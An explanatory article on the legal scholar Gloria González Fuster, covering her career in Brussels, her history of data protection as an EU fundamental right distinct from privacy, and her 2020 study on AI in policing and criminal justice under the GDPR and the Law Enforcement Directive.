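# Gloria González Fuster: from data protection law to the regulation of AI

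## Education, posts and professional circles

Gloria González Fuster, born in Barcelona in 1975, is a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking university of Brussels. She directs its research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) and specialises in European Union law on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Much of Europe's regulation of AI comes from that law, because developers train AI systems on data about people, and police forces, employers and banks use them to make decisions about people. The rules on personal data therefore applied to AI years before the EU had a law specifically on AI. In her doctorate and 2014 book, González Fuster traced how the protection of personal data became a fundamental right in the EU. She later wrote a study for the European Parliament on AI in policing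 (2020) and co-edited a commentary on the EU's AI law (2026).

Three legal texts recur in her work. The oldest is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter), in effect the Union's bill of rights. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, and since December 2009 it has bound them, and the member states when they apply EU law. Article 7 protects private life, and Article 8 adds a right to personal data protection, which sets conditions for any use of personal data, private or not. The EU's Court of Justice can strike down EU legislation that breaches either article.

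The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, turns the right in Article 8 into detailed rules. A company or public body that uses personal data must have a legal ground, tell people what it does with their data, and give them a copy if they ask. An independent data protection authority in each country supervises compliance and can impose fines. Police and criminal justice authorities follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016.

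The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Most other systems face light duties or none. The GDPR still applies, so anyone who builds or uses an AI system that handles personal data has to comply with both laws.

### From journalism to law

Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) lists four degrees in its profile of González Fuster, each from a different university, including a doctorate from VUB itself. She first studied journalism at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, which awarded her a licentiate, the long first degree of the old Spanish system, on 2 July 1998. Her studies there included an Erasmus exchange at Université Paris 8 in 1995. She then studied modern languages and literature, with English and Russian, at the French-speaking Université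 libre de Bruxelles (ULB), and graduated on 30 June 2000. ULB and VUB are separate institutions, though both names mean "Free University of Brussels".

González Fuster's first recorded post in Brussels was as an assistant in the European Commission's education and culture department, where she worked on town-twinning (partnerships between municipalities in different countries) in the citizenship unit from September 2001 to January 2006. From February to the end of May 2006 she worked at the Education, Audiovisual and Culture Executive Agency, which runs EU funding programmes on the Commission's behalf. On 31 August 2006 she obtained a licentiate in law from the Universidad Nacional de Educación a Distancia (UNED), Spain's distance-learning university. Going by the dates, she must have done most of that degree while working for the Commission.

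González Fuster explains how she came to data protection in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *In my ideal world everyone understands that if we want to control …*, a short first-person portrait. She loved being able to download any music she wanted, and wondered whether it was legal, whether anyone could find out, and what that meant for her privacy. According to re:publica's *Gloria González Fuster*, a speaker biography from the 2016 Berlin digital-society conference, she spent more than a decade promoting "copyleft" artists in the Spanish media. These artists let others copy and share their work on condition that the copies stay equally free. In 2016 she was still writing a regular column for the magazine *Blisstopic*.

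In the portrait, she calls her appointment as a doctoral researcher at VUB the turning point of her career. She had "little research experience, no network" and a mixed CV, and she credits the law professor Serge Gutwirth with taking a chance on her. VUB awarded her the doctorate in law on 31 May 2013 for her thesis, *The emergence of personal data protection as a fundamental right of the European Union*. She is still interested in the field's history. When asked for her dream, she names time in libraries and archives to research how people who still worked on typewriters invented data protection law in the 1970s.

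### Posts at VUB

González Fuster joined LSTS, where Gutwirth was one of the two founding leaders, as a doctoral researcher. VUB's profile and portrait give no date for the appointment, but it fell between her departure from the Commission's agency in mid-2006 and her doctorate in 2013.

LSTS belongs to VUB's Faculty of Law and Criminology but also works with philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists of technology. On its *About us* page, LSTS lists AI, health, surveillance, discrimination, gender and cybersecurity among its subjects and says it is known abroad for privacy and data protection law. It also houses several smaller centres, including the Brussels Privacy Hub and a laboratory that studies how organisations should assess the privacy risks of their projects in advance. Gutwirth and Paul De Hert, another VUB law professor, led the group from its launch in 2003. According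 to LSTS, González Fuster and Mireille Hildebrandt, a scholar of law and computer science, succeeded them as co-directors in mid-June 2019. González Fuster has been sole director since February 2024. She is also responsible for the base funding that VUB has given LSTS since January 2024 as one of its "large research groups".

A research professor at VUB is a member of the professorial staff who mainly does research and teaches little. Her academic title is harder to interpret because these posts vary widely in size. A 2026 vacancy, Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Professor (research) in the Life Sciences*, offers one tenth of a full-time job for three years, with teaching that consists mostly of supervising master's and doctoral students. At the other end of the range, VUB's Research Council appointed Hildebrandt in 2015 to a tenured research professorship with its own theme, "Interfacing Law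 and Technology".

González Fuster's post also has a theme, "Digitalisation & a Europe of rights and freedoms". VUB describes it as a BOF position, meaning that it is financed by the Bijzonder Onderzoeksfonds, the Flemish government's fund for university research. It seems to date from October 2021. She was already a research professor in 2016, according to her re:publica biography, but neither that biography nor the LSTS announcement of June 2019 mentions a theme, although the announcement does give Hildebrandt's. The theme appears in her entry on the old website of the Brussels Privacy Hub, which the Hub replaced in May 2022. The only source for a precise start is an online directory entry, W@'s *Prof. Gloria González Fuster*, which lists her research professorship as "October 2021 - Present". That is thin evidence, but the date falls between the LSTS announcement and the replacement of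 the Hub's website, and academic appointments in Flanders usually begin in October.

Her title has since changed on at least one site. VUB's research portal still listed her as Research Professor in May 2026, while LSTS's *Gloria González Fuster*, the group's biography of its director, listed her as Associate Professor in September and November 2026. Both titles can be correct, because "research" describes the kind of post and "associate" the grade, but there are signs of a real change. The LSTS biography no longer mentions the BOF position, and it adds a third VUB course, an introduction to legal research taught in French, to the two on the portal (privacy and data protection law, and a course on Brussels as a city and its law). VUB also records an undated "tenure track" mandate in her name. Tenure track is a fixed-term appointment that becomes permanent after a successful assessment, and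 at Flemish universities success normally brings promotion to the grade they translate as associate professor. She was most likely promoted this way during 2026, though these VUB and LSTS pages give no date.

### The Hub and the two conferences

Because the EU writes its data protection law in Brussels, VUB's researchers have set up several meeting places there for people in the field. Christopher Kuner, a law professor who also practises at the firm Wilson Sonsini, founded the Brussels Privacy Hub with De Hert in 2014. The Hub does research, but its particular purpose is to bring academics together with EU policymakers, regulators, companies and campaign groups. It runs mainly on LSTS's resources, supplemented by research grants, private donations and training income.

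In 2017, re:publica listed González Fuster as responsible for education at the Hub. In 2019 she was coordinating its data protection summer school, later renamed the Summer Academy for Global Privacy Law. She had handed over the coordination by the time the Hub's old website closed in 2022, but stayed on as an associated senior fellow.

The largest gathering in the field is the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), held in Brussels every year. Research groups at VUB, Namur and Tilburg founded it in 2007, and 20 academic centres now support it. CPDP invites industry, regulators, academics and activists, and says it does not seek easy consensus. The 2026 edition, the 19th, had about 150 panels over three days in May, and Digital Watch's *Europe's digital crossroads* (2026) noted that AI governance had become increasingly prominent there. González Fuster joined CPDP's scientific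 committee in May 2025, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. FARI's *Gloria González Fuster*, an older biography from the Brussels AI institute, already lists her on the advisory board of Privacy Salon, the non-profit association that runs the conference.

Privacy Camp is smaller and more openly political. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, organises it with LSTS and other partners. Attendance is free, and EDRi put yearly turnout at more than 300 advocates, activists, academics and policymakers in *#PrivacyCamp25*, its announcement of the 13th edition. The theme that year was resilience and resistance "in Times of Deregulation and Authoritarianism". González Fuster has sat on the content committee for several editions, including 2021, 2022 and 2024. LSTS named three committee members for 2022. She also gave the welcoming words in September 2025.

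Her committee roles at both CPDP and Privacy Camp indicate where she stands. CPDP deliberately avoids aligning its platform with any one side, while Privacy Camp exists to strengthen digital rights campaigners. She has helped with Privacy Camp's programme for much longer than she has sat on a CPDP committee.

### Advice, editing and a new European network

González Fuster has also advised the Commission on the GDPR since 2017, a year before the law began to apply, as a member of its Multistakeholder Expert Group. According to Europalov's *Om komiteen*, the group's task is to help the Commission identify problems in applying the GDPR from the viewpoint of those the law affects, and to suggest solutions. It cannot make decisions. In April 2018, when the Hub's co-founder Christopher Kuner had just joined, the group had 27 members from universities, law firms, campaign groups and business, according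 to Wilson Sonsini's *Christopher Kuner Appointed to European Commission Expert Group on GDPR* (2018).

In preparing its 2024 review of the GDPR, for example, the European Commission used its *Questionnaire MSK 2024 report* (2023) to ask the group's members about their experience with the law, first at a meeting on 27 October 2023 and then in writing, with answers due by 18 November. The Commission drew on their input for its report, along with the positions of governments and data protection authorities. It planned to publish only a summary of the written answers, but González Fuster put her own 14-page response online in March 2025.

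González Fuster is an associate editor of the *European Data Protection Law Review* and sits on the editorial board of Asser Press and Springer's Information Technology and Law book series. She helps steer the Data Protection Law Scholars Network and plan the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. Since December 2024 she has been a professorial fellow at UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute in Bruges, where, according to the institute's page *González Fuster, Gloria*, she works on data governance and AI regulation.

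Her newest role is chair of "Moving Data for Europe", or MoveDataMove, a research network under the European programme COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology). COST pays for researchers to meet, train and visit one another, but not for the research itself. The network studies what its members call user-driven data access. EU law now gives people various rights to obtain data and take them elsewhere. A patient, for example, could ask the maker of a health app for her records and pass them to a medical research team. Few people use their rights this way, which COST attributes to low visibility, gaps in knowledge and uncertainty about how the rights work in practice. It adds that the rules themselves may also need to be reviewed.

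MoveDataMove has three working groups to deal with this. The first will follow law and policy in the EU, the United Kingdom and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The second will test the rights in health and tourism, and the third will bring data access into research methods and teaching. The network also intends to make policy recommendations based on its findings.

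The application was submitted for the October 2025 deadline, with Belgium as main proposer and partners from 34 countries, including Belgium. COST (2026) approved it on 19 May 2026 as one of 80 new networks. Such networks normally run for four years from the first meeting of their management committee, so this one would end around 2030.

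## Data protection as a right of its own

In the preamble to the EU Charter, the EU institutions declared that they were reaffirming existing rights, based on the member states' common constitutional traditions, the EU treaties and the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. But none of these sources contained the right to personal data protection that appears in Article 8. In *The Emergence of Personal Data Protection as a Fundamental Right of the EU*, González Fuster (2014) asks how a new right could enter EU law as if it already existed.

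Her answer, which she first worked out in her doctoral thesis, concerns how lawmakers and judges used the terms "privacy", "private life" and "data protection". For decades, they sometimes treated the terms as interchangeable, which made a new rule look like the continuation of an old one. At other times they distinguished between them, which made room for a new right.

### Reading law as text

González Fuster studies how the law changed and mostly leaves aside why. Her evidence is the wording of statutes, treaties, drafts and judgments, and she discusses politics or technology only where that wording reflects them. Her approach owes much to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the philosopher Jacques Derrida, from whom she takes the idea that a legal term never has a final meaning. A court has to decide what the term means in the case before it, but a later court can read it differently. Drafters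 also tend to write new rules in familiar terms so that lawyers will recognise them as law. Much legal change therefore happens when someone reinterprets an old term.

EU law has 24 official languages, and every language version of a law counts as an original. Corresponding words in different versions therefore have the same meaning in EU law, even if dictionaries define them differently. In the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR, the English "privacy" corresponds to *intimidad* in Spanish and *Privatsphäre* in German. In a 2002 directive on electronic communications, "privacy" sometimes corresponds to *Datenschutz*, the ordinary German word for data protection. A German and an English lawyer could read the same directive and reasonably disagree about whether privacy and data protection are the same thing. González Fuster concludes that European data protection owes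 much to "processes of legally upheld miscommunication".

### From Hesse to the Charter

In the late 1960s, writers in the United States, above all the legal scholar Alan Westin, reacted to government computers by redefining privacy as control over information about oneself. Their work led to the doctrine of "fair information practices", under which whoever keeps records on people owes them certain duties, and people may see and correct their records. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies.

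European legislators had the same worry about computers, but most did not frame it as a privacy issue. The German state of Hesse passed the first law with *Datenschutz* in its name in October 1970. The law covered only public authorities and defined *Datenschutz* as keeping records safe from anyone without authority to read, change or destroy them. It also let people demand corrections and created a commissioner, whose tasks included watching how computers shifted the balance of power between the state's institutions.

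Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, after a public outcry over the 1969 census. Swedish had no close equivalent of "privacy", so the legislators wrote about *integritet*, or personal integrity. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a permit from a new Data Inspection Board, and applications soon overwhelmed it. West Germany's federal law of 1977 prohibited the processing of personal data unless a law allowed it or the person consented. González Fuster traces the mention of consent in Article 8 to this statute.

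A March 1974 article in *Le Monde* prompted France's data protection law. It revealed SAFARI, a project to link public bodies' files through a single identification number for each person. The law of January 1978 opens with the principle that computers must serve the citizen, and forbids their use to harm human identity, human rights, private life or public freedoms. Its drafters deliberately made private life one concern among several. The law also regulated automated decision-making, four decades before the GDPR applied.

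A few countries went further and wrote rules on data into their constitutions. Portugal's 1976 constitution included a general right of access that was not tied to privacy. Austria gave constitutional force to a "fundamental right to data protection" in 1978, although it linked that right to private life. Spain's constitution of the same year only required parliament to legislate on computers. The Spanish Constitutional Court later read this requirement as containing a right to data protection and set out the core of that right in November 2000, a week before the EU institutions proclaimed the Charter.

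Two international texts then grouped these varied laws under common names. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, issued guidelines that, under direct American influence, treated them all as privacy laws. The Council of Europe called the same field "data protection" in its Convention 108, which opened for signature on 28 January 1981. It defined the purpose of the field as securing people's rights and freedoms, "in particular" their right to privacy, when others process their data automatically. Both texts also promoted the free flow of data between countries. González Fuster regards the wording that singles out privacy as a misreading of the national laws, since hardly any of them had named privacy as their main aim. The EU still copied that wording into its 1995 directive, which also extended the rules to paper files.

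The Charter's drafters started from this formula too. A draft of February 2000 gave everyone a right to protection for their personal data, but the accompanying comments described data protection as "an aspect of respect for privacy". In May the drafters tried a right to decide who may see and use one's data instead. Some members wanted to delete the article and mention data protection under private life. Daniel Tarschys, who represented the Swedish government, supported a separate article but asked for the heading "personal data protection". By July the text was almost final, and the remark about privacy had disappeared from the comments. According to the official explanations, Article 8 is based on the European Convention, Convention 108, the 1995 directive and an article of the EC Treaty, none of which mentions a right to personal data protection.

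The book gives strong evidence that the right was new, although Portugal, Austria and Spain already had comparable constitutional provisions. So did Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Poland, but they were not yet members in 2000, and the Charter's preamble refers to traditions common to the member states. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg treated data protection as part of privacy, while Denmark had no firm constitutional basis for either. The explanations to Article 8 do not cite national constitutions.

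González Fuster ends her history with the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR. The Commission kept the formula from Convention 108 but changed its last term, so that data protection law would serve "in particular" the right to the protection of personal data. The word "privacy" almost disappeared from the text. Few people seemed to mind, and privacy professionals went on discussing the proposal as a privacy law.

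### Articles 7 and 8 compared

González Fuster and Hijmans (2019) quote the two articles one after the other in a working paper. Article 7 is a single sentence, while Article 8 has three paragraphs that set out basic rules for anyone who uses personal data.

| | Article 7 | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Private and family life, home and communications | Personal data, whether private or not |
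| Conditions for using data | None stated | Fair processing, for specified purposes, with consent or another basis in law |
| What a person can demand | Respect, without further detail | Access to the data and correction of errors |
| Supervision | None stated | An independent authority |
| Equivalent in the European Convention | Article 8 of the Convention | No separate right |

Under Article 52 of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning, though EU law may give more protection. Judges therefore interpret Article 7, on private life, in line with the Strasbourg court's decisions. Article 8, on data protection, has no counterpart in the Convention, even though the Strasbourg court treats parts of data protection as belonging to private life. Any limitation of either right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary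 and proportionate.

A furniture shop's list of customers' names and delivery addresses contains nothing intimate, but it consists of personal data because each entry relates to an identifiable person. The standards of Article 8 therefore apply. The shop needs a specified purpose (delivering the furniture) and a legal basis (the contract of sale). A customer can ask to see her entry and have a wrong house number corrected. If the shop sells the list to an advertiser, it must justify that new use separately. In practice, the GDPR imposes these duties on the shop.

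Article 7 gives the customer much less protection, at least on its wording. It would matter more if the shop sold hospital beds, because an address on the list would then suggest that somebody there was ill.

Lawyers also disagree about how the parts of Article 8 fit together. Some read all three paragraphs as the content of the right, so a shop that meets their conditions fully respects its customers' right. Others find the right only in the first paragraph and treat the other two as conditions for restricting it. The shop would then interfere with the right each time it wrote down an address, and would always need a justification. González Fuster calls this second reading a right for data to be "let alone". She grants that the phrase "protection of personal data" makes it sound plausible, but points out that the name was already misleading in Hesse in 1970, where the law sheltered data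 from outsiders but also dealt with correction, supervision and the power of public bodies. Her history therefore supports the first reading, though she notes that the Court of Justice had not clearly chosen between them.

### Do the two rights really differ?

Two years before the book, González Fuster and Gellert (2012), in *The fundamental right of data protection in the European Union*, called the new right "uncharted". The right was in the Charter, but its content was still largely undefined. The Court of Justice had been inconsistent about whether data protection was separate from privacy. In 2003 it had interpreted the 1995 directive through the Convention's right to private life. In June 2010, in *Bavarian Lager*, it separated the two. A beer importer wanted the names of everyone who had attended a meeting with the Commission, and the Court held that the Commission had to apply data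 protection law in full, not only ask whether disclosure would harm anyone's privacy.

Less than five months later, the Court merged the rights again in *Schecke*, a case about farmers whose names and EU subsidies appeared on a public website. The Court spoke of one right to respect for private life with regard to the processing of personal data, based on Articles 7 and 8 together and covering any information about an identifiable person. The furniture shop's list would fall under both articles on that approach. In two copyright cases of 2011 and 2012, the Court relied on Article 8 of the Charter without tying it to the Convention.

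Many scholars see privacy and data protection as more closely linked than González Fuster does. Some call data protection the offspring of privacy, and others describe the two as overlapping or as non-identical twins. The German government told the Council of Europe in 2012 that it found the two hard to distinguish, because German lawyers derive data protection from privacy. González Fuster replies that the link is a product of history and could have been otherwise, since several countries regulated data for years without basing their laws on privacy. She considers the connection "contingent" and unstable, though not permanently severed, and thinks courts can strengthen or weaken it.

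*Digital Rights Ireland* tested this view in April 2014, shortly before the book came out. The Court of Justice found a breach of both rights and struck down the Data Retention Directive, which had required telecoms companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Rauchegger (2015), in her review *G. González Fuster, The Emergence of Personal Data Protection*, remarked that the Court did not distinguish between the two rights, and that this would not surprise readers of the book.

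That is a little too strong, because the Court did ask separately whether the directive destroyed the essence of each right. It found that the essence of Article 7 survived because the companies did not store the content of calls and messages, and that of Article 8 because the directive included some rules on data security. It also treated the mere processing of personal data as an interference with Article 8, a reading that González Fuster's history counts against. But the Court examined the two rights together when it decided proportionality, which was the decisive question.

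Rauchegger's remark also raises a difficulty for the theory. If González Fuster expects courts to join the two rights in some cases and separate them in others, no single judgment can prove her wrong. The best defence is that her main claims are historical and can be checked. The documents support her on whether the early laws named privacy as their purpose and whether the Charter's drafters dropped the comment about privacy. Her method is less useful for predicting what the Court will do next, and she says that it cannot give Article 8 a fixed content. Another reviewer, David Erdos (2015), called the book "meticulously researched" in the *Cambridge Law Journal* and expected it to remain an essential reference for many years.

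The dispute is still open. Albers (2026), in *Conceptions of Data Protection and Privacy*, argues that data protection is a new and distinct part of fundamental rights, but that all the other fundamental rights contribute to it. Like González Fuster, Albers does not treat privacy as its only source. This view also resembles the French law of 1978, which lists many things that computers must not harm.

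### From the right to its enforcement

While the EU was still negotiating the GDPR, González Fuster (2015) warned in *Beyond the GDPR, above the GDPR* that a weak GDPR could weaken the interpretation of the right to data protection itself. She admitted that this idea might sound like "heresy to constitutional lawyers", since a fundamental right in principle stands above ordinary legislation. She was therefore relieved that the Court of Justice had meanwhile committed itself to "effective and complete protection". The Court relied on that aim in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, for example, when it held that people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain results about them.

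Such judgments help only if somebody enforces them. Gentile observes in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection* that the Court has steadily expanded the right, yet critics have heavily attacked its enforcement, "and not without reason". According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, González Fuster is principal investigator of ALTEP-DP, a project on the enforcement and jurisdiction of EU data protection law "under and beyond" the GDPR. Jurisdiction matters because many companies operate across the EU from one country. If a Belgian complains about a company with its European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish data protection authority normally leads the case. In 2020 González Fuster also helped coordinate a "Repair Café for Digital Rights" in Brussels.

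Much depends on how the authorities handle complaints. In January 2025 González Fuster gave a talk to the Data Protection Law Scholars Network and LSTS on two new judgments of the Court of Justice. In one case, a man had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months, and the authority refused to deal with a further one because it considered it excessive. The Court held that the number of complaints alone does not justify a refusal, and that an authority has to show that the person is abusing the right to complain.

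The other judgment concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online and made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse had complained about this to the French authority, which rejected the complaint. The Court found that a company does not generally need to know a customer's title to sell a ticket. As with the delivery addresses, the data look trivial, and the objection is that the seller had no good reason to demand them. González Fuster spoke at a Brussels conference in May 2025 about the collection of data on gender and the inferences that others draw from them.

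Her other work that year also examined how well the law protects people in practice. On 28 January, Europe's Data Protection Day and the anniversary of Convention 108, she published an opinion piece, "Protecting data (better) beyond the GDPR", in the Spanish journal *La Ley Privacidad*. In March, she answered the Commission's GDPR questionnaire.

In September 2025 González Fuster discussed the *Latombe* judgment on a podcast, days after the EU's General Court issued it on the 3rd. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had asked the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul a 2023 Commission decision that allows companies to send personal data to certified firms in the United States without extra safeguards. He argued, among other things, that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent. The General Court dismissed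 his case, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. In October González Fuster gave a second interview, in Spanish, titled "What did Latombe miss?", which suggests that she thought there were more arguments against the decision than he had made.

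## AI in policing and criminal justice: the 2020 study

In *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, a study she finished in July 2020, González Fuster examined how well EU law protects people when police forces and courts rely on AI. In criminal matters, these bodies follow the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). The European Parliament commissioned the study for its civil liberties committee, which was already drafting a resolution on the subject.

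For the study, González Fuster read laws, judgments and policy papers, along with reports by data protection authorities, academics, companies and campaign groups, but collected no new data. She understood AI broadly, as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, so some of her examples are fairly simple scoring systems. She left out criminals' use of AI.

### What police and border authorities were using

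Predictive policing software uses patterns in past data to estimate where crimes will happen, or who will commit or be victims of them. One of González Fuster's main examples is the Gangs Violence Matrix, which London's Metropolitan Police had used since 2012. It scored people, including minors, on evidence of past violence and on police intelligence, and labelled each person red, amber or green. Amnesty International complained that nobody outside the police could tell how the scores related to enforcement. In 2018 the British data protection authority found that the matrix broke data protection law, and the police are believed to have removed many people from it since.

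Such systems can also reinforce existing patrol patterns. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more offences there, and software that learns from those records will send them back. This can happen even when the software only marks hotspots on a map. Data protection law offers little help if the software uses no personal data.

Courts and regulators disagreed about facial recognition. In 2019 the High Court of England and Wales accepted South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal reversed that judgment a month after the study came out. A French court stopped a facial recognition trial at the gates of two high schools, partly because pupils could not freely refuse consent. Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality for using facial recognition to monitor school attendance,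 but allowed some uses by the police. González Fuster also discusses Clearview AI, an American company that lets police search for a face among pictures it has copied from online platforms. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate their work, doubted that any EU or national law allowed the police to use it.

European judges rarely used prediction tools in criminal trials, so her examples from criminal justice are mostly American and British. The best known is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS rated black defendants as risky far more often than white ones, though other researchers disputed the analysis. In England, Durham's police used a similar tool to help decide what to do with people in custody. The tool originally drew on a private company's consumer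 profiles.

Airlines must send passenger name records, the details travellers give when they book, to national units, which compare them with databases and pre-set criteria before the plane lands. In a 2017 opinion on a planned agreement with Canada, the Court of Justice said that such criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a person must re-examine every match. Challenges to the EU's own passenger records law were still pending in 2020. The Court upheld that law in June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly and ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement.

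González Fuster gives most space to ETIAS, a travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, which the EU was still building. The system compares applicants' answers on an online form with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. The indicators can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. They may not be based on race or religion, among other things, but González Fuster warns that using education and occupation could still allow discrimination. If an applicant matches an indicator, an official must assess the application individually and cannot refuse it automatically.

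Four sets of data protection rules apply to ETIAS, depending on who handles the data and why. The notice applicants receive covers rights such as access and correction, but omits the GDPR's right to object to profiling and its safeguards on automated decisions. An applicant would have trouble finding out which rights she has, let alone using them.

González Fuster finds that AI in policing and criminal justice puts other Charter rights at stake besides data protection and private life. Facial recognition cameras can discourage people from joining a demonstration, which affects freedom of expression and assembly. A suspect who cannot find out how software produced a score cannot properly contest it, which weakens the right to a fair trial. She treats children separately because police databases include them and many had begun to join climate protests.

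She identifies a gap in data protection law, which gives extra protection to data on ethnicity, health and religion, among others, but not to data on gender, despite wide agreement that AI can discriminate against women.

A Dutch case from February 2020 involved several of these rights. The government had linked data on work, taxes, housing and benefits in a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing fraud. The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, because people could not know how the system assessed risk or defend themselves against the result. The court also saw a danger of bias, such as against people with an immigrant background.

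### Why the GDPR is not enough

In 2020 the EU debate on AI usually started from the GDPR. Many participants, including the Commission, pointed to Article 22, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. González Fuster objects that police work often falls under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), whose safeguards are similar but not equivalent to the GDPR's. Even where the GDPR applies, to fight crime, EU or national law may restrict the rights it grants, and the LED allows similar restrictions. She concludes that nobody should assume existing law protects people well enough.

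Suppose that software flags a man as a likely fraudster. If his bank runs the software and closes his account, the GDPR applies. If the police run it as part of a crime prediction system and put him under investigation, they follow the national law that implements the LED. The annex to the study compares the two laws, and applied to this man the comparison looks like this:

| Safeguard | Flagged by his bank (GDPR) | Flagged by the police (LED) |
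|---|---|---|
| Information | The bank must tell him about a fully automated decision, its logic and its likely consequences | No equivalent duty |
| Access | He can get a copy of his data | He can ask for access, but the police need not give him a copy |
| Correction and deletion | He can demand both | He can ask for both, but the police may refuse in some cases |
| Objection | He can object to profiling based on the bank's interests | No equivalent right |
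| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Prohibited unless needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on his explicit consent | Prohibited unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards |
| Challenging such a decision | He can ask for human review, give his view and contest the result | The law must provide for human review; only the preamble mentions a challenge |
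| Advance assessment of risks | The bank must seek the views of those affected where appropriate | The police must assess high risks, but need not ask those affected |

The man may not get the protection in the table. Czech law, for instance, lets organisations under the GDPR delay answering people's requests in order to fight crime if they notify the data protection authority, and courts can do so without notifying it. Czech police can refuse access if it would endanger their work, but they must keep a record of their reasons for three years. If nobody tells the man that the software flagged him, he has little reason to make a request.

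The rules on automated decisions are also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer looks at the score and then opens an investigation, the police can say that a person decided. In 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed this loophole under the GDPR by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The legal comparison is the strongest part of the study because anyone can check it against the two laws, but it does not show how often people lose protection in practice. González Fuster notes that no official overview of the national restrictions existed, and that in July 2020 the European Data Protection Board's web page for guidance on police and justice was empty. Her evidence justifies the thorough review of the law she asks for, but it cannot establish how badly the law was failing.

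### Ethics, experiments and secret research

Ethics was a large part of the EU's early AI policy. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust, but the group wrote only about ethics and robustness. It also used the term "fundamental rights" for moral entitlements that people have whether or not the law recognises them. González Fuster calls this "peculiarly troublesome" from a legal perspective, because readers could no longer tell which duties were binding.

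González Fuster's main concern is what people can do when something goes wrong. Someone flagged by police software can go to court if the police break the law, but has no comparable remedy if they breach an ethics guideline. By 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had counted more than 160 sets of AI guidelines, and critics suspected that some companies promoted ethics to avoid regulation. González Fuster accepts that ethical guidance can be useful, but fears that it distracts from legal duties as long as nobody clarifies how the two relate.

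She also rejects the enthusiasm for experiments in the Commission's digital policy. Experimenting and accepting failure may make economic sense in some fields, she writes, but "cannot be the most appropriate formula when fundamental rights are manifestly at stake". A failed policing experiment can lead to a wrongful arrest, as happened in Detroit after facial recognition software misidentified a man.

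The EU was also funding such technology through its research programmes, often with little information available to the public. The best-known project was iBorderCtrl, which tried to build an automated lie detector for travellers and kept many of its results from the public. ROBORDER, a project on border surveillance by unmanned vehicles, appeared to treat all its results as confidential. TENSOR developed tools to detect terrorist activity online, including chatbots, and ended in November 2019. Its website listed four reports as public, but none dealt with law or ethics and none could be downloaded.

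González Fuster accepts some secrecy in security research, but she sees no good reason to hide reports on legal and ethical compliance, because the Commission's own guidance did not call for classifying them. She also has doubts about the ethics review of funding applications. Reviewers sometimes presented duties under the GDPR as "ethics requirements", although researchers have to obey the GDPR anyway, and not every reviewer knew data protection law well. The Commission's advice to applicants wrongly suggested that the LED could apply to research simply because the data came from the police.

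### Her recommendations

The study ends with six recommendations:

1. Examine all the relevant law, including the LED, national exceptions and actual enforcement, and check whether measures short of new legislation would be enough.
2. Design AI rules for policing from the start, because police exemptions could otherwise cancel out general rules. Where secrecy is unavoidable, other forms of supervision should make up for it.
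3. Consider special rules for live facial recognition in public places, and for algorithmic decisions by the police more generally.
4. Clarify how ethical guidance relates to legally binding rights.
5. Make EU-funded AI research more transparent and give researchers better guidance.
6. Watch the technology that governments introduced against Covid-19, since the police might later gain access to the data.

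These proposals are cautious and do not include a ban. González Fuster accepts that AI "can be of substantial use" in law enforcement and criminal justice. She suggests that the way authorities introduced the technology may have caused some of the controversy, and that better rules could make people trust it more. Police forces also had practical reasons to adopt it, such as tight budgets and growing amounts of data. But the study does not measure how many crimes any system helped to prevent or solve, so it cannot show whether the benefits of a particular use outweigh the harm to people's rights.

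### Parliament's resolution

Parliament went much further in its non-binding resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, adopted on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It opposed the use of AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime. It also called for a ban on private facial recognition databases such as Clearview's, and a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime. Police forces and courts would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using any AI system. Members rejected amendments that, according to critics quoted by Computer Weekly, would have made mass surveillance possible.

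Parliament shared several of González Fuster's concerns. It promised a study of how the LED worked in practice, especially with new technologies, and asked the Commission to consider whether police use of AI needed specific legislation. It also criticised iBorderCtrl and told the Commission to stop funding biometric research likely to lead to indiscriminate mass surveillance.

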